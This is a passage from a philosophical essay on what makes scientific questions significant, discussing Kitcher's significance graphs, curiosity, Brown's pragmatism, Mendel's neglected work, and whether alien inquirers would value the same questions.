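| Embryo study | 20 × 0.25 = 5 | 60 × 0.25 = 15 | 20 × 0.25 = 5 |

With the original weights, the embryo study comes last. If people cared less about health and more about how living things work, it would come first, even though the facts about syphilis and sea urchins would be the same. The microscope search ranks above the survey in both cases, and would with any weights that gave health some importance, because both projects get all their significance from the question of what causes syphilis. So interests matter when we compare projects that serve different roots, but the facts can determine which of two projects serving the same root is more significant.

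The last column shows what happens when an arrow changes. After the discovery, the survey would score zero even if people cared ten times as much about health, because ten times zero is still zero. It could become significant again only through another connection, for instance if health officials needed it to decide where to send doctors.

On Kitcher's account, interests determine the weights of the roots, and facts about the world determine the arrows. This division is not perfectly clean, partly because a graph can only include the connections people know about when they draw it. The survey's fraction of 0.3 was an estimate, and perhaps no seasonal pattern could have led anyone to the bacterium. Magnus considers using ideal graphs instead, whose arrows would represent the real connections. Such a graph would connect heredity to Mendel's peas even when hardly anyone saw the connection. But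 he notes that ideal graphs are hard to use for choosing research, because people who already knew every connection would see no need to investigate any of them, and many of these connections are what scientists ought to investigate. It seems best to keep both kinds of graph. We can use the graph from the time to judge whether physicians chose sensibly, and the ideal one to judge whether the survey could have helped.

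Interests can also affect the arrows. Someone who wants to know how living things grow because she is amazed by trees will learn less from sea urchins than someone who is amazed by animals. We could split the root into separate questions about plants and animals, but then we would need a separate root for every particular interest people have.

Kitcher also needs to explain what makes one thing relevant to another. Whitcomb (2018), in *Some Epistemic Roles for Curiosity*, finds this approach more promising than other attempts to base significance on curiosity, but thinks philosophers still have to work out what relevance is. On a loose enough notion, everything is relevant to everything. If Descartes' evil demon existed and deceived us about the whole world, we could trust no observation, so the question of whether it exists has some connection to every part of science. Brown concludes that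 having many connections does not make a question significant. One could use the fractions to reply that ruling out the demon would hardly help anyone find the cause of syphilis. But this reply relies on judging case by case how much one answer helps with another, without a general theory of relevance.

### Natural curiosity

Practical need accounts for some of the roots. If it accounted for all of them, Magnus points out, the only significant truths would be those that help us control nature. Kitcher avoids this result by adding natural curiosity, a widely shared human interest in certain broad questions, such as how plants and animals grow or what the world was like long ago. Another of Magnus's examples is "What's out there?", asked about the night sky.

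Kitcher thinks certain aspects of nature surprise us partly because of human capacities and partly because of the cultures we grow up in. We expect other people to see the point of asking about them. He admits that this explanation is commonplace and will disappoint anyone hoping for a grand theory on which science has overriding importance.

Tracing significance to broad questions solves a problem that Whitcomb finds in simpler accounts. Suppose a truth is significant for a person exactly when it answers a question she is curious about now. We usually stop being curious about a question once we know the answer, so hardly anything she knew could be significant for her. Defining significance by what she would be curious about if she knew all the facts is no better, because she would have no questions left. Kitcher can say that what we know about genes is still significant because it is relevant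 to how a seed becomes a plant, a question that nobody has fully answered and that people are still curious about.

But people are also curious about trivia. Whitcomb describes an experiment in which the psychologist Min Jeong Kang and colleagues (2009) asked people trivia questions and had them guess the answers and rate their curiosity. One to two weeks later, those who had guessed wrong were more likely to remember the right answer if they had been more curious about it. Their curiosity was real, but nobody would make these questions the roots of a science.

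Kitcher therefore appeals to "healthy curiosity". We accept that people's interests vary a good deal, but we think something is wrong with a person who obsesses over trifles or is curious about nothing. If healthy curiosity is curiosity about things that deserve it, then some questions are worth asking whatever people want, and the objectivist is right. Kitcher presumably means the curiosity that most people share, since he traces it to human capacities and cultures, but then someone who loves counting letters is unusual rather than mistaken.

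Grimm finds Kitcher's description of the questions that interest us rather vague and tries to improve on it. He separates curiosity that comes from puzzlement from curiosity that comes from practical concerns. Many academics like to hear which professors are changing universities, but they would soon tire of such news from Alpha Centauri, which suggests that they care because moves closer to home might affect them. Our curiosity about the tides comes from puzzlement. We notice that the water is sometimes high and sometimes low, and want to know what makes the difference. Grimm thinks that questions of the form "Why this rather than that?" have a lasting interest for us apart from their uses.

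We can ask why almost anything is one way rather than another, which explains why curiosity about the world seems to have no limit. But for the same reason, being able to ask such a question does not separate significant questions from trivial ones. For example, we can ask why two grains of sand are two millimeters apart rather than three. Most people don't find this puzzling, but saying so only restates that they aren't curious about it.

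### Brown's objections

Brown calls natural curiosity "a weak peg" on which to hang the significance of science, and gives four reasons. The first is that curiosity seems to fail Kitcher's own test for aims of science. If Kitcher answers that people who see no value in learning how living things grow lack healthy curiosity, a physicist could say the same about people who don't see the point of knowing the laws of nature.

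Kitcher can partly answer this by agreeing that the laws matter to people who are curious about them, since he denies only that they matter regardless of what anyone wants. The physicist's remark supports objectivism only if incurious people are missing something they have reason to care about. But Kitcher himself seems to suggest this when he calls extreme dullness and obsession pathological. If he means only that such people are rare, his position is consistent, but he cannot then say that the contented letter counter should have chosen a better subject.

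Brown also thinks curiosity is too subjective. He finds it hard to believe that work at the edge of physics matters only because of its possible uses and a feeling. Many people will share this reaction, but it is closer to a rejection of Kitcher's conclusion than to an argument against it. Anyone who holds that significance depends on interests already accepts that it depends partly on states of mind. Moreover, only the roots depend on a feeling, so whether sequencing a worm's genome will help explain how animals develop does not.

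The third objection is that practical needs will outweigh curiosity. Mild curiosity, even when many people share it, counts for very little beside disease and hunger. If health had a weight of 99 in the invented example and living things had a weight of 1, the embryo study's score would fall from 5 to 0.25. The American Scientist review of Kitcher's book pointed out that the National Institutes of Health, which funds American medical research, had a budget many times larger than the National Science Foundation's, and took this as evidence that democracy already affects what scientists study.

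Budgets are only a rough guide to what people are curious about, since biologists can study embryos with money meant for medicine. Even if practical research usually gets funded ahead of research driven by curiosity, this would show that epistemic significance is often small, not that it comes from something other than curiosity. Someone can believe that finding out about dinosaurs matters for its own sake and that curing cancer matters far more. A question of small significance can also be worth pursuing if it costs little to answer.

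Brown's last objection is that curiosity varies between fields. The Nobel-winning microbiologist Salvador Luria admitted "a lack of enthusiasm" for the big problems of the universe and the early Earth. If people like Luria don't care about the questions that drive physicists, it seems Kitcher must either conclude that physics has little epistemic significance or let physicists decide how much it has. Brown considers the second option elitist, and it would fit badly with Kitcher's hope that citizens could help decide what research to pursue.

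Luria's boredom with the origin of the universe doesn't refute Kitcher, who claims only that many people share an interest in certain questions. Luria may have been bored partly because he saw no way to make progress on the subject. As Brown mentions, microbiologists work on concrete problems on which they can make obvious progress. Grimm adds that people can spend their lives beside the sea without wondering about the tides because work, illness or depression leaves them no room for it. He thinks the question can still have some value for them, which other things outweigh. Neither reply shows that Luria secretly cared about cosmology. Brown also says that, in his experience, many people are unimpressed by questions such as "What is knowledge?", but this leaves open how widely people share an interest in stars or living things.

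Magnus raises a related problem by imagining a woman who knows nothing about agriculture and hears from farmers about a blight that kills banana plants. She eats bananas, so she will see the blight as a problem however the farmers present it. Her curiosity about a broad scientific question is less stable. Teachers know that what interests students depends on how they present a topic, and even on whether the class meets before or after lunch and whether the room has windows. Magnus concludes that curiosity does make some questions significant for us, but is too changeable to determine what Kitcher's well-informed citizens would choose.

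This seems more damaging than variation between people. Kitcher could accept that cosmology matters to physicists and not to Luria, but if Luria's curiosity depended on the room he was sitting in, even the claim that cosmology was insignificant *for Luria* might be neither true nor false. The best reply is that many ordinary preferences also vary with circumstances. How much someone enjoys a song depends on her mood, but over many occasions we can still find out what music she likes. In the same way, people's curiosity might give a root question only a rough weight. The embryo study, which trails the seasonal survey by a single point in the invented example, would then have no definite rank relative to it. The microscope search would still rank above the survey, because that comparison doesn't depend on how the two roots are weighted.

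### Problems that interrupt a practice

Brown proposes a different starting point, taken from the American pragmatists Charles Peirce and John Dewey. Peirce distinguished genuine doubt from what Brown calls "paper doubt". A walker who comes to an unexpected fork in a path has a genuine doubt and must choose one way, at least tentatively, before going on. Descartes resolved to doubt everything he could, but Peirce thought this doubt was feigned. Turning a sentence into a question does not give anyone a reason to look for the answer.

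Peirce wrote mainly about beliefs and doubts, while Dewey wrote about whole situations, which include people, their surroundings and what they are trying to do. Suppose a doctor sees familiar symptoms and prescribes the usual antibiotic. If the patient recovers, there is nothing to investigate. If the patient stays ill, the doctor has to look for more evidence and other explanations. The doctor did not choose this problem and can't get rid of it by losing interest.

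On Brown's account, an inquiry is significant only if it addresses a genuine problem, one that disrupts something people do. Its significance depends on how important the practice is and how badly the problem disrupts it. Vaccination is so important to medicine that even slight uncertainty about a vaccine's side effects is crucial. Conversely, someone who cares little about high-energy physics could still agree that a problem that disrupted the whole field was significant. Brown doesn't think we can measure importance and disruption precisely. To judge them, we need to know the practice well and have some sympathy with the people whose work has been interrupted.

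The practice doesn't have to be useful in the ordinary sense. A composer stuck halfway through a concerto has a genuine problem. So do astronomers who find that galaxies rotate too fast for the gravity of the matter they can see, which is one reason they believe in dark matter. Brown can therefore say that the dark matter question is significant without claiming the answer will be useful or relying on anyone's idle curiosity. He can also explain why Descartes's demon is not a significant scientific problem, since it hasn't stopped any scientist's work.

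Brown argues that significance graphs also give the wrong result for new fields. Chaos theory, computer science and Darwin's theory of evolution aroused intense interest early on, when they had fewer connections to the rest of science. This would be a good objection if significance depended on the number of arrows, but in a graph with weighted arrows, one strong arrow can be enough. Darwin's theory bears directly on how living things came to be as they are, which many people already wanted to know.

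New questions are also a difficulty for Brown, because a problem can't disrupt a practice that doesn't exist yet. The child looking up at a Tyrannosaurus in the museum wants to know what dinosaurs were like, but no problem has disrupted anything the child was doing. Brown says that curiosity becomes significant when it leads people to discover genuine problems, but the child's curiosity seems to be enough to make the question significant.

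A more basic worry is that Brown has only replaced the question of which problems matter with the question of which practices do. Suppose a club has spent years counting the e's in a library, and the library then throws out half of its books without keeping a list. This is a genuine problem for the club and severely disrupts its practice. An astrologer who learns of another planet may be in the same position. Brown can say that these problems have little significance because the practices have little importance. But then most of the difference between these problems and the one about vaccines comes from the importance of the practices, and we still need to explain that importance.

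Brown answers briefly that how scientific practices come to matter is a complicated piece of history, and that we can be more certain that they matter than of any attempt to explain why in more basic terms. This is reasonable for vaccination, since nobody needs a philosophical theory to see that preventing disease is important. It is less helpful for high-energy physics, because its value was part of the dispute when Congress argued about the Superconducting Super Collider. Defenders of high-energy physics could say that it leads to useful technology, that people want to know what the universe is made of, or that fundamental laws explain a great deal. These reasons appeal to practical need, curiosity and explanatory depth, so the original dispute returns. An objectivist could accept everything Brown says about disruption and add that physics is an important practice because of what it explains.

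Brown's account still improves on the graphs in one respect, because it explains why some questions are urgent and others can wait. Kitcher later turned to the same tradition, and in 2013 he set out to revive Dewey's program for the philosophy of science, in which philosophers would ask how research relates to people's lives and to the structure of their societies. But people have different practices and value them differently. Brown asks us to imagine giving little importance to high-energy physics. A physicist who has spent thirty years in the field would give it far more importance, and would therefore rank a problem in it much higher.

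## Whose interests count, and whether they can be mistaken

When a physicist and someone who cares little about physics rank the same problem differently, both may be right about what matters to them. But a government deciding whether to build an accelerator can't follow both rankings. Anyone who holds the interest-dependent view therefore has to say whose interests count. They might be the interests of a single investigator, a discipline, a society or all of humanity, or the interests people would have if they were fully informed. The choice affects both what is significant and whether people can be mistaken about it.

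### Mendel's paper in 1866

Gregor Mendel's experiments are a good test because few people thought them important when he published them, though almost everyone does now. Mendel, a friar in Brünn (now Brno, in the Czech Republic), crossed varieties of garden pea between 1856 and 1863 and counted how many offspring had each trait. He concluded that parents pass on separate "elements" that do not blend. According to *Bicentennial of Gregor Johann Mendel's birth*, he lectured on his results twice in 1865, published them in 1866 and sent the paper to botanists across Europe. The only notable response came from Carl von Nägeli, a professor in Munich, who treated his conclusions with "mistrustful caution". Several authors mentioned the paper over the next 34 years, but *Johann Gregor Mendel* dates any real understanding of it to around 1900, when three botanists got the same results. Charles Darwin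 owned a book that summarized the experiments, but *Mendel and Darwin* notes that those pages are still uncut in his copy.

If the investigator's own interests count, the work was significant in 1866 because Mendel cared about it. Historians disagree about why he did. Some think he wanted to know whether hybrids can give rise to new species, and cared about inheritance only as far as it bore on that question. Van Dijk, Weissing and Ellis (2018) argue instead, in *How Mendel’s Interest in Inheritance Grew out of Plant Improvement*, that he began by trying to breed better plants and came to want to understand inheritance itself. If the first group is right, the experiments were significant to Mendel for a different reason from the one we now honor them for.

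Nägeli was interested in heredity too, and later published his own theory of it, but he didn't believe Mendel's result. Mendel held that some offspring of a hybrid breed true for one parent's trait because they have entirely lost the other parent's element. Nägeli thought they must still carry some of it, and expected them to vary again eventually if Mendel kept inbreeding them. He was wrong about the peas, so he underestimated how much he could learn from them. Judged by his own interests, the experiments were more significant than he realized.

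The standard of a discipline's interests is harder to apply, because we have to choose the discipline. Earlier botanists who studied hybrids had mostly crossed different species and compared whole plants, while Mendel crossed varieties within a species and followed individual traits, so his work was an odd contribution to their subject. It is central to genetics, but William Bateson gave that field its name only in 1906. Judging a piece of work by the interests of the discipline that grew out of it would make the work of astrology's founders as significant as Mendel's.

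The people of Brünn did discuss whether Mendel's crosses mattered to them. Van Dijk and his coauthors found that a local newspaper reported in July 1861 that his improved vegetables and flowers could do a lot for an important trade in the suburbs. Four days later, a reply in another newspaper said that seed catalogs already listed many excellent varieties, so such small experiments had hardly any economic importance. Both writers cared about the local economy, but they disagreed about whether Mendel's plants would help it, which is a question of fact, so at least one of them was mistaken.

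Neither newspaper mentioned laws of inheritance, though Brünn had a large wool industry and so had reason to care about those too. In 1837 Cyrill Napp, abbot of the monastery Mendel later joined, told a meeting of sheep breeders that they should be asking "what is inherited and how?" By that standard the pea experiments were significant for the town, even if its sheep breeders would have waited a long time for any benefit.

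If everyone's interests count, including those of people not yet born, Mendel's experiments were very significant in 1866, because much of modern medicine and plant breeding depends on genetics. But nobody alive then could have known this. Kitcher distinguishes between judging an activity by whether it succeeds and judging it by whether people did as well as they could with what they knew. A botanist who put Mendel's paper aside could have been reasonable and still have missed something important.

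Kitcher is reluctant to let the whole species decide what a rich democracy should study, because he doubts that people who share no democratic ideals could deliberate together. But he doesn't think the democracy's citizens may ignore outsiders, since money they spend on diabetes might have gone to malaria. He would therefore let only the citizens vote, after they have learned what outsiders want, and would also have them consider future generations. He admits that he has no compelling defense of this compromise. Even with one, it would be an odd account of significance, because whether malaria research matters to someone who has malaria surely doesn't depend on who gets to vote.

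### Simon's case for the individual

Jeremy Simon thinks that one person's interest is enough to make a question significant. In *The Proper Ends of Science* (2006), he argues that Kitcher can't fully explain what science aims at without using moral concepts. Simon wants an aim that still depends on context but can be explained without them. On his view, we can say what science aims at without first deciding how to weigh people's wishes fairly. Whether anyone ought to pursue a given question remains a separate moral issue.

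Simon also appeals to history. As Magnus recounts, he fears that a community that pursues only widely shared interests will stifle people like Galileo, Robert Boyle and Ignaz Semmelweis, the physician who urged doctors to wash their hands before delivering babies. Simon says that few of their contemporaries cared about the questions they studied, and that we can recognize their work as science only if one person's interest is enough to make a question legitimate. Magnus doubts the examples, because all three arguably worked on problems that were central at the time, but he thinks Mendel illustrates the point well.

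Tying significance to individuals also would not remove Simon's worry that a social revolution could turn an experiment into non-science. Magnus points out that if only significant work were science, an epidemiologist tallying syphilis cases would stop doing science whenever she grew bored with the work. Simon accepts something close to this, since he grants that two people could pursue identical projects while only one of them was doing science, because their motives differed.

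Simon's standard also counts too many projects as significant. In 1855 Napp had a heated greenhouse built for Mendel's experiments. He would presumably have refused to pay for someone to count the e's in the monastery library, however keen that person was. If one person's interest is enough, both projects are significant, and the standard gives Napp no reason to prefer Mendel's. It describes what matters to each investigator, but most disputes about significance concern what should matter to other people.

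Magnus suggests two ways for a community to support unpopular work without adopting Simon's standard. A community that knows basic research often has surprising results could set aside some money for long shots. It could also favor research on broad questions that most people are curious about. The first suggestion provides no way to choose among long shots. The second is more helpful, since many people have wondered why children resemble their parents, but it would have helped Mendel only if someone in charge of the money had seen what peas could reveal about heredity.

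### What people would want if they were informed

Perhaps the interests that count are the ones people would have after an informed discussion. Kitcher rejects what he calls "vulgar democracy", in which science follows the majority's existing preferences, because people often form these on impulse or in ignorance. He imagines citizens choosing research with advice from experts, after learning why various projects matter and listening to one another's needs. He calls science "well ordered" if it pursues the projects these citizens would choose, whether or not anyone ever holds such a discussion.

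This would probably not have saved Mendel's work from neglect. The citizens would have learned the best science of the 1860s, and the experts on plant hybrids would have included Nägeli. If the citizens had instead known all the facts, they would have had no reason to fund the experiments. Railton's account of what is good for a person suggests a way around this problem. He asks what a fully informed version of the person would want the actual person to want. A fully informed adviser to the botanists of 1866 would have had nothing left to learn, but could still have told them to read Mendel.

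However, there may be no single answer to what informed people would want. Magnus borrows this objection from the philosophers David Sobel and Connie Rosati, who raised it against a theory of well-being. On that theory, the best life for a person is the one she would prefer if she knew about every life she could lead. Applied to research, the objection goes roughly like this:

1. What people come to want when they learn a great deal depends partly on the order and setting in which they learn it.
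2. No order or setting is the correct one.
3. So there is often no fact about what people would want if they were informed, but only about what they would want after learning things in a particular way.

Suppose Clara hears a gripping talk about how octopuses think, then one about the early universe when she is tired. She votes to study octopuses. If the organizers had reversed the order of the talks, she would have voted to study the early universe. Either way, she would have had the same information and made no mistake.

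The comparison with taste in music is less helpful here. We can discover someone's taste by watching what they play over many evenings, but a person can hear about the early universe for the first time only once. We could imagine averaging Clara's votes over every possible schedule, but we would have to decide how much each schedule counts, which would raise the same question about which one is correct.

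The argument does not undermine every comparison. Clara would presumably prefer either subject to counting letters, whatever the schedule. Practical concerns, like the one about banana blight, are also fairly stable. So informed preferences yield a partial ranking, as the objectivist's measures of explanation did. Magnus concludes that we can't use Kitcher's ideal to decide how to divide money between space exploration and particle physics. We can still use it to recognize that something has gone wrong if research on a mild, rare complaint crowds out research on a severe, common one.

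Some people might no longer be the same person once they were informed. Magnus describes a devotee of astrology whose whole sense of who she is depends on it. To deliberate as Kitcher imagines, she would have to accept that Mercury is basically a ball of hot rock, and Magnus thinks that someone who accepted this would no longer be her. We could then learn little from that imaginary person's preferences about what is significant for the real one. Magnus would exclude such extreme cases from the deliberation, which seems reasonable for setting a research budget, but it means that this version gives no answer for a few people.

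Informed people might also agree on the wrong things. Kitcher leaves open whether some ends are worthy regardless of what anyone prefers. He calls science well ordered in the weak sense if it matches what informed citizens would choose, and well ordered in the strong sense if their values are also objectively good. A society's research could therefore be well ordered in the weak sense and still address the wrong subjects. But Kitcher doubts that anyone can give a satisfactory account of the objective good, and without one we could not identify this kind of mistake.

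### How interests affect the answer

The sociologist Max Weber defended a version of the interest-dependent view almost a century before Kitcher. In his essay on "objectivity" in social science (1904), he argued that reality is endless, that we can study only a small part of it, and that our values determine which part is worth studying. He called this connection value-relevance. Historians study the rise of capitalism rather than the scratches on every coin because capitalism bears on what people in their culture care about. But Weber held that once they have chosen a question, they must not let their values decide the answer. He wrote that a sound proof in social science should convince even someone from a distant culture who does not share the values behind the question.

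Weber also denied that the most general truths are always the most significant. A law that held in every society would have to leave out nearly everything distinctive about each one, so it would be of little use to someone who wanted to know how a particular society came to be as it is. He thought natural scientists do value laws for their generality. But in his lecture "Science as a Vocation" (1917), he said that they presuppose these laws are worth knowing, which no science can prove.

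On Weber's account, a culture can be mistaken about what its values require. Scholars can show people that their chosen means will not achieve their ends, or that two of their aims conflict. Weber did not think scholars could show that people's ultimate values are mistaken. He expected these values to change, and researchers to move on to other questions when that happened.

The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson argues that interests do more than select the question. In *Knowledge, Human Interests, and Objectivity in Feminist Epistemology* (1995), she points out that an account can be entirely true and still be biased because of what it omits. Suppose a report on factory accidents lists every injury that a careless worker caused and none that a faulty machine caused. Every entry is true, but the report would mislead anyone using it to make the factory safer.

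Every report leaves out some truths, so that alone cannot make this report biased. Nobody would complain that it omits the color of the machines. We object that it omits their faults because we want to know why people get hurt, and the faults are part of the answer. So to decide whether an account is unbiased, we have to know what question it is meant to answer, and we ask that question because of our interests.

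This does not make bias a matter of opinion. Once we want to know what causes the injuries, the report distorts the answer whether or not its author cares about machines. The author might reply that the factory's owner asked only which workers needed more training. The list might then be a complete answer to that question, and the workers could object that the owner had asked the wrong one. They would be saying that their interests should count too, which again raises the question of whose interests determine significance.

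An objectivist can agree with nearly all of this. Anderson explains why an answer to a given question must include some truths and may omit others. She also holds that questions get their importance from human interests, but her point about bias does not establish this. Even if some questions mattered more than others regardless of what anyone wanted, an account could still be biased relative to a question in the way she describes.

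### Grimm on what deserves our interest

A middle position would still trace importance to human life, but would let people be wrong about which questions are interesting as well as about what would help answer them. Grimm (2011) tries to work out such a position in *What Is Interesting?*, beginning with a distinction between topics that are *of interest* to someone and topics that are *interesting*. The location of the dentist's office is of interest to a patient, but it is not an interesting topic. Even intense curiosity is not a reliable sign that a question is interesting, because people can be desperate to remember who sang a certain song without thinking the question interesting. Conversely, Grimm suspects that many people who bought Stephen Hawking's *A Brief History of Time* and gave up after a few pages still found the origin of the universe interesting, but decided that the book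 was beyond them.

He then proposes that other topics get their interest from three basic questions about what exists, how it works and how it came to be as it is. Grimm excludes the number of grains of sand in a patch of desert from the first question because we want to know what *kinds* of things there are, and a random patch of sand is not a kind. This is an appeal to joint-carving. He supports it with creatures that seem to cross the boundaries we expect. Fireflies fascinate us because we don't expect animals to light up, and polar bears because we don't expect large warm-blooded animals to survive where they do.

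Grimm argues that the three questions come down to one interest, in how things depend on one another:

- We ask what kinds of things there are because different kinds have different causal powers, and so affect other things differently.
- We ask how something works because we want to know how its parts depend on one another. Newton's second law is interesting because it relates force, mass and acceleration.
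- We ask how something got to be the way it is because we want to know how its present state depends on its past.

So far an objectivist could agree, since what depends on what is a fact about the world. But Grimm adds a fourth question, "How should I live?", which he considers the most interesting of all and the source of the others' interest. To live well, we have to work out what a good life is and then bring it about, which requires knowing what effects our actions will have. Here he draws on James Woodward, who holds that we care about causes because we can use them to change things. Grimm says we just do find the question of how to live interesting.

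Grimm accepts that this blurs the line between practical and epistemic significance. If topics are ultimately interesting because of their connection to living well, then even our purest curiosity has a practical basis. He regards this as a discovery about epistemic significance, not as a reason to reject the account. But this conclusion depends on whether the interesting topics really are the ones connected to living well, and he raises several cases that make this doubtful.

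Millions of people want to know about the love lives of actors, but some philosophers regard such celebrity gossip as rubbish. Grimm defends the interest on the grounds that most people find wealth and fame attractive, and celebrities are something like experiments that show whether these things make people happy. This also explains why readers may lose interest in a star's eighth stay at a rehabilitation clinic, since they have already learned the lesson. But if this were the main reason, people would be more eager to read a careful survey of wealth and happiness than a story about one actor's divorce, and few are. Grimm says only that the search for guidance is part of the explanation, and allows that we may also enjoy seeing powerful people fail. That is probably true, but then much of the appetite for gossip is not a response to anything that makes the topic worthy of interest.

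Grimm's second case is a child who learns about solar eclipses at school and wants to know everything about them, without hoping to control eclipses or anything else. Grimm first suggests that an interest in causes began with practical needs and spread to things we cannot affect, much as a habit of saving useful objects can lead to stamp collecting. This may well be how humans came to care about eclipses, but it does not show that eclipses deserve the child's attention, and the comparison with stamp collecting suggests, if anything, that they don't.

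He also suggests that understanding the world may be part of the best kind of life, as philosophers since Aristotle have often thought. Then the child is already living well by learning about eclipses, and needs no further purpose. Here he takes the child's enthusiasm more seriously, but his reply creates a problem for the rest of his account. Presumably someone who devotes her mind to eclipses lives better than someone who devotes it to the positions of sand grains, so something about eclipses must make the difference. It can't be that knowing about them is part of living well, because that is what we are trying to explain. If the difference is that eclipses reveal more about how the world works, then explanatory depth is what makes knowledge of them significant, as objectivists have argued.

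The third case is the question of where one's next meal is coming from. Hardly anything matters more to a hungry person's well-being, yet the question does not seem interesting. Grimm admits that he has no good answer to this case. One might say that the question is too particular, and that how people in general can get enough to eat is interesting. This seems right, but both questions are closely connected to living well, so the reply relies on generality to separate them. A topic can therefore be vital to someone's life without being interesting, and the eclipses suggest that the reverse is also possible.

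Even so, Grimm is right that people can misjudge what is interesting. He thinks individual things may legitimately fascinate one person and bore another, depending on what they expect. In a world where nearly every animal glowed, people would take fireflies for granted and marvel at the housefly. But he thinks someone who doesn't care what the universe is like, or how to live, fails to appreciate a question that really is interesting.

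### Three ways to be wrong

People are most often mistaken about how one question bears on another. Nägeli underestimated Mendel's pea experiments because he had a false belief about heredity, and a Brünn newspaper misjudged what new vegetables would do for the local economy. Every version of the view allows this kind of mistake, except one that makes a question significant for someone whenever she feels interested in it. Even Simon's version allows it, as long as it counts someone's interest in heredity and not just her enthusiasm for a particular experiment.

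People can also be wrong about whether they have a problem. A doctor who starts to doubt a working treatment for no reason may feel as uncertain as one whose patient stays ill. But on Dewey's view, as Brown explains it, the only thing wrong in the first case is the doctor's state of mind. A practice can also be in trouble before anyone in it notices.

The third kind of mistake is to care about the wrong things, and the versions differ on it. Suppose a botanist in 1866 wanted only to name and classify mosses, and had no interest in heredity or in anything that knowledge of heredity might serve. If only her own interests count, she made no mistake by leaving Mendel's paper unread. If the interests of humanity count, the paper was significant, though not for her. To say that she herself had reason to care about heredity, we would need something like Kitcher's strong sense of well-ordered science,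 or Grimm's claim that some questions deserve everyone's interest.

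## Whether inquirers unlike us would find the same questions important

If some questions deserve everyone's interest, creatures with very different bodies and lives should have reason to ask them too. One way to test the objectivist view, then, is to imagine inquirers who share as little as possible with us and ask whether they would rank questions in the same order. Capable inquirers should tend to arrive at our ranking wherever they start if it comes from features of the truths, such as how much they explain. If it comes from human needs and curiosity, creatures without them should rank questions differently.

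Agreement between humans and aliens about which questions are important would be more informative than disagreement, because even an objectivist expects some inquirers to be mistaken. Nägeli cared about heredity and still misjudged the importance of Mendel's pea experiments, and aliens could make similar mistakes. But agreement supports objectivism only if it would be surprising on the view that significance depends on interests. We have no alien scientists to observe, so philosophers have had to argue about what they would study.

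### Moles, porpoises and the stars

In *Extraterrestrial Science*, the philosopher Nicholas Rescher describes science as an interaction between nature and the beings who inquire into it. Even if nature is the same everywhere, science also depends on the inquirers' bodies and societies. He compares the science of remote aliens to the science of our own remote future, which we could not understand today.

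He expects aliens to study different topics and hold different theories from ours, because their needs, senses and surroundings would differ. Research tends to follow practical interests, so intelligent porpoises might have a superb theory of how water flows and no science of crystals. Molelike creatures that lived in the dark might never study optics or astronomy. The inhabitants of a planet without lightning or naturally magnetic rocks might have no occasion to study electricity and magnetism. *Xenology*, a book about extraterrestrial life, adds that a Newton who had started from geology instead of astronomy might have found the laws of heat and diffusion before the law of gravity.

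The laws of physics presumably hold on the aliens' planet too. IAI's *Aliens might not have the same physics as us* mentions that nineteenth-century scientists worked out the second law of thermodynamics with primitive engines and flasks of gas, and that physicists have recently confirmed it for black holes merging more than a billion light-years away. But a law can hold where nobody cares about it, as Mendel's laws did for the peas in Brünn in 1866, when his work was largely ignored.

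People who search for signals from other civilizations often expect advanced sciences to converge anyway. The philosopher Gonzalo Munévar suggests that they would because, as a science grows in scope, the creatures who produce it have to account for features found throughout the universe. Moles who wanted to know why the ground warms and cools would eventually have to infer that something above it gives off heat. Humans have made similar inferences, since physicists study radio waves, which nobody can see. This answers the point about senses well, but it is a weaker answer to the point about needs, because the porpoises might discover that crystals exist and still not care how they form.

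In *Beyond Experience* (2001), the philosopher Norman Swartz doubts for a different reason that aliens would converge on our science. He thinks science depends on individual genius as much as music does, and he no more expects aliens to have duplicated our physics than to have composed Beethoven's *Waldstein Sonata*. Before Newton, nobody had imagined that a falling stone attracts the Earth just as the Earth attracts the stone. Leibniz invented calculus independently, but he did not also invent Newton's mechanics.

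The comparison with music seems too strong. Three botanists independently reached Mendel's results around 1900, whereas nobody has independently composed the *Waldstein*. In any case, Swartz's examples concern answers rather than questions. Many people before Newton wanted to know why the planets move as they do, so even if only he could have found the answer, others thought the question important.

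### Minsky on ideas that any mind would find

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, argues in *Communication with Alien Intelligence* (1985) that aliens would think much as we do. His reason is that every problem-solver has limited space, time and materials, and a mind that has to manage these will do better if it can represent objects, causes and goals.

He illustrates the need for objects with a scene that has 50 features. These can combine in about a quadrillion ways (2 to the 50th power), so a mind that remembered only whole scenes would almost never see the same one twice and could not learn from experience. A mind that groups features into objects can recognize a predator it has seen before, even when the light and background have changed.

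Minsky's second argument is that some ideas have no simple rivals. He and his student Daniel Bobrow examined the simplest Turing machines, which are imaginary computers that follow a short list of rules for reading and writing symbols. Of the first few thousand, some stopped, many erased their input, and most got stuck repeating the same steps. The few that did anything interesting all counted in a rudimentary way, by adding one symbol after another to a string. A mind that develops by trying simple processes first should therefore discover counting early, and would be unlikely to find a different system that does the same job.

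We can see how isolated arithmetic is by trying to change it slightly. Suppose we treat 139 and 145 as the same number. Then their difference, 6, must equal zero, so 4 plus 5 is 3. Mathematicians use such systems, but a farmer could not use one to keep track of sheep.

Minsky's arguments make it plausible that aliens would learn to count. They don't show that aliens would want to know the same things we do, since a shopkeeper and an astronomer both use arithmetic but ask different questions. Minsky concedes that his arguments may apply only to fairly early stages, when beings are still concerned with survival, communication and control of the physical world. Beings past that stage might value things whose importance we could not appreciate. So he and Rescher disagree less than they seem to, because aliens could share some of our basic tools of thought, as Minsky expects, and still study different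 topics, as Rescher expects.

### Sharing categories and caring about the same questions

Inquirers who share categories, meaning that they sort the world into the same kinds of things, may still care about different questions. A hunter and a zoologist can both tell a deer from an elk but want to know different things about them. Inquirers can also share a question without sharing all their categories. Early Greek philosophers asked what everything consists of, and particle physicists ask this too, using categories that the Greeks lacked.

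*The Non-Optimality of Scientific Knowledge* (2026) suggests that aliens might have a science that fits all the same observations as ours but uses categories so different that we would not recognize it. They might, for example, find our concept of a chemical bond arbitrary. Swartz gives the example of quantum mechanics, which physicists formulated in two ways in the 1920s, one using equations for waves and the other using matrices, which are tables of numbers. If two civilizations had each invented only one of these kinds of mathematics, neither could have read the other's physics, even though both would have been trying to find out how atoms behave.

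If very different inquirers arrived at the same categories, that would be some evidence that those categories reflect real divisions in the world. But a truth stated in those categories can still be trivial, such as the distance between two grains of sand. So objectivists about significance need inquirers to agree on which questions matter, not only on categories.

Aliens might not be interested in scientific questions at all. *What If Aliens Don't Actually Do Science?* (Whiteson and Warner) asks how we know that even technologically advanced aliens want to understand the universe, or have anyone whose job is to try. *Do aliens do physics?* (Whiteson, 2026) considers whether aliens might have developed their technology without theories to explain it. People, for example, brewed beer for thousands of years before anyone knew what yeast was.

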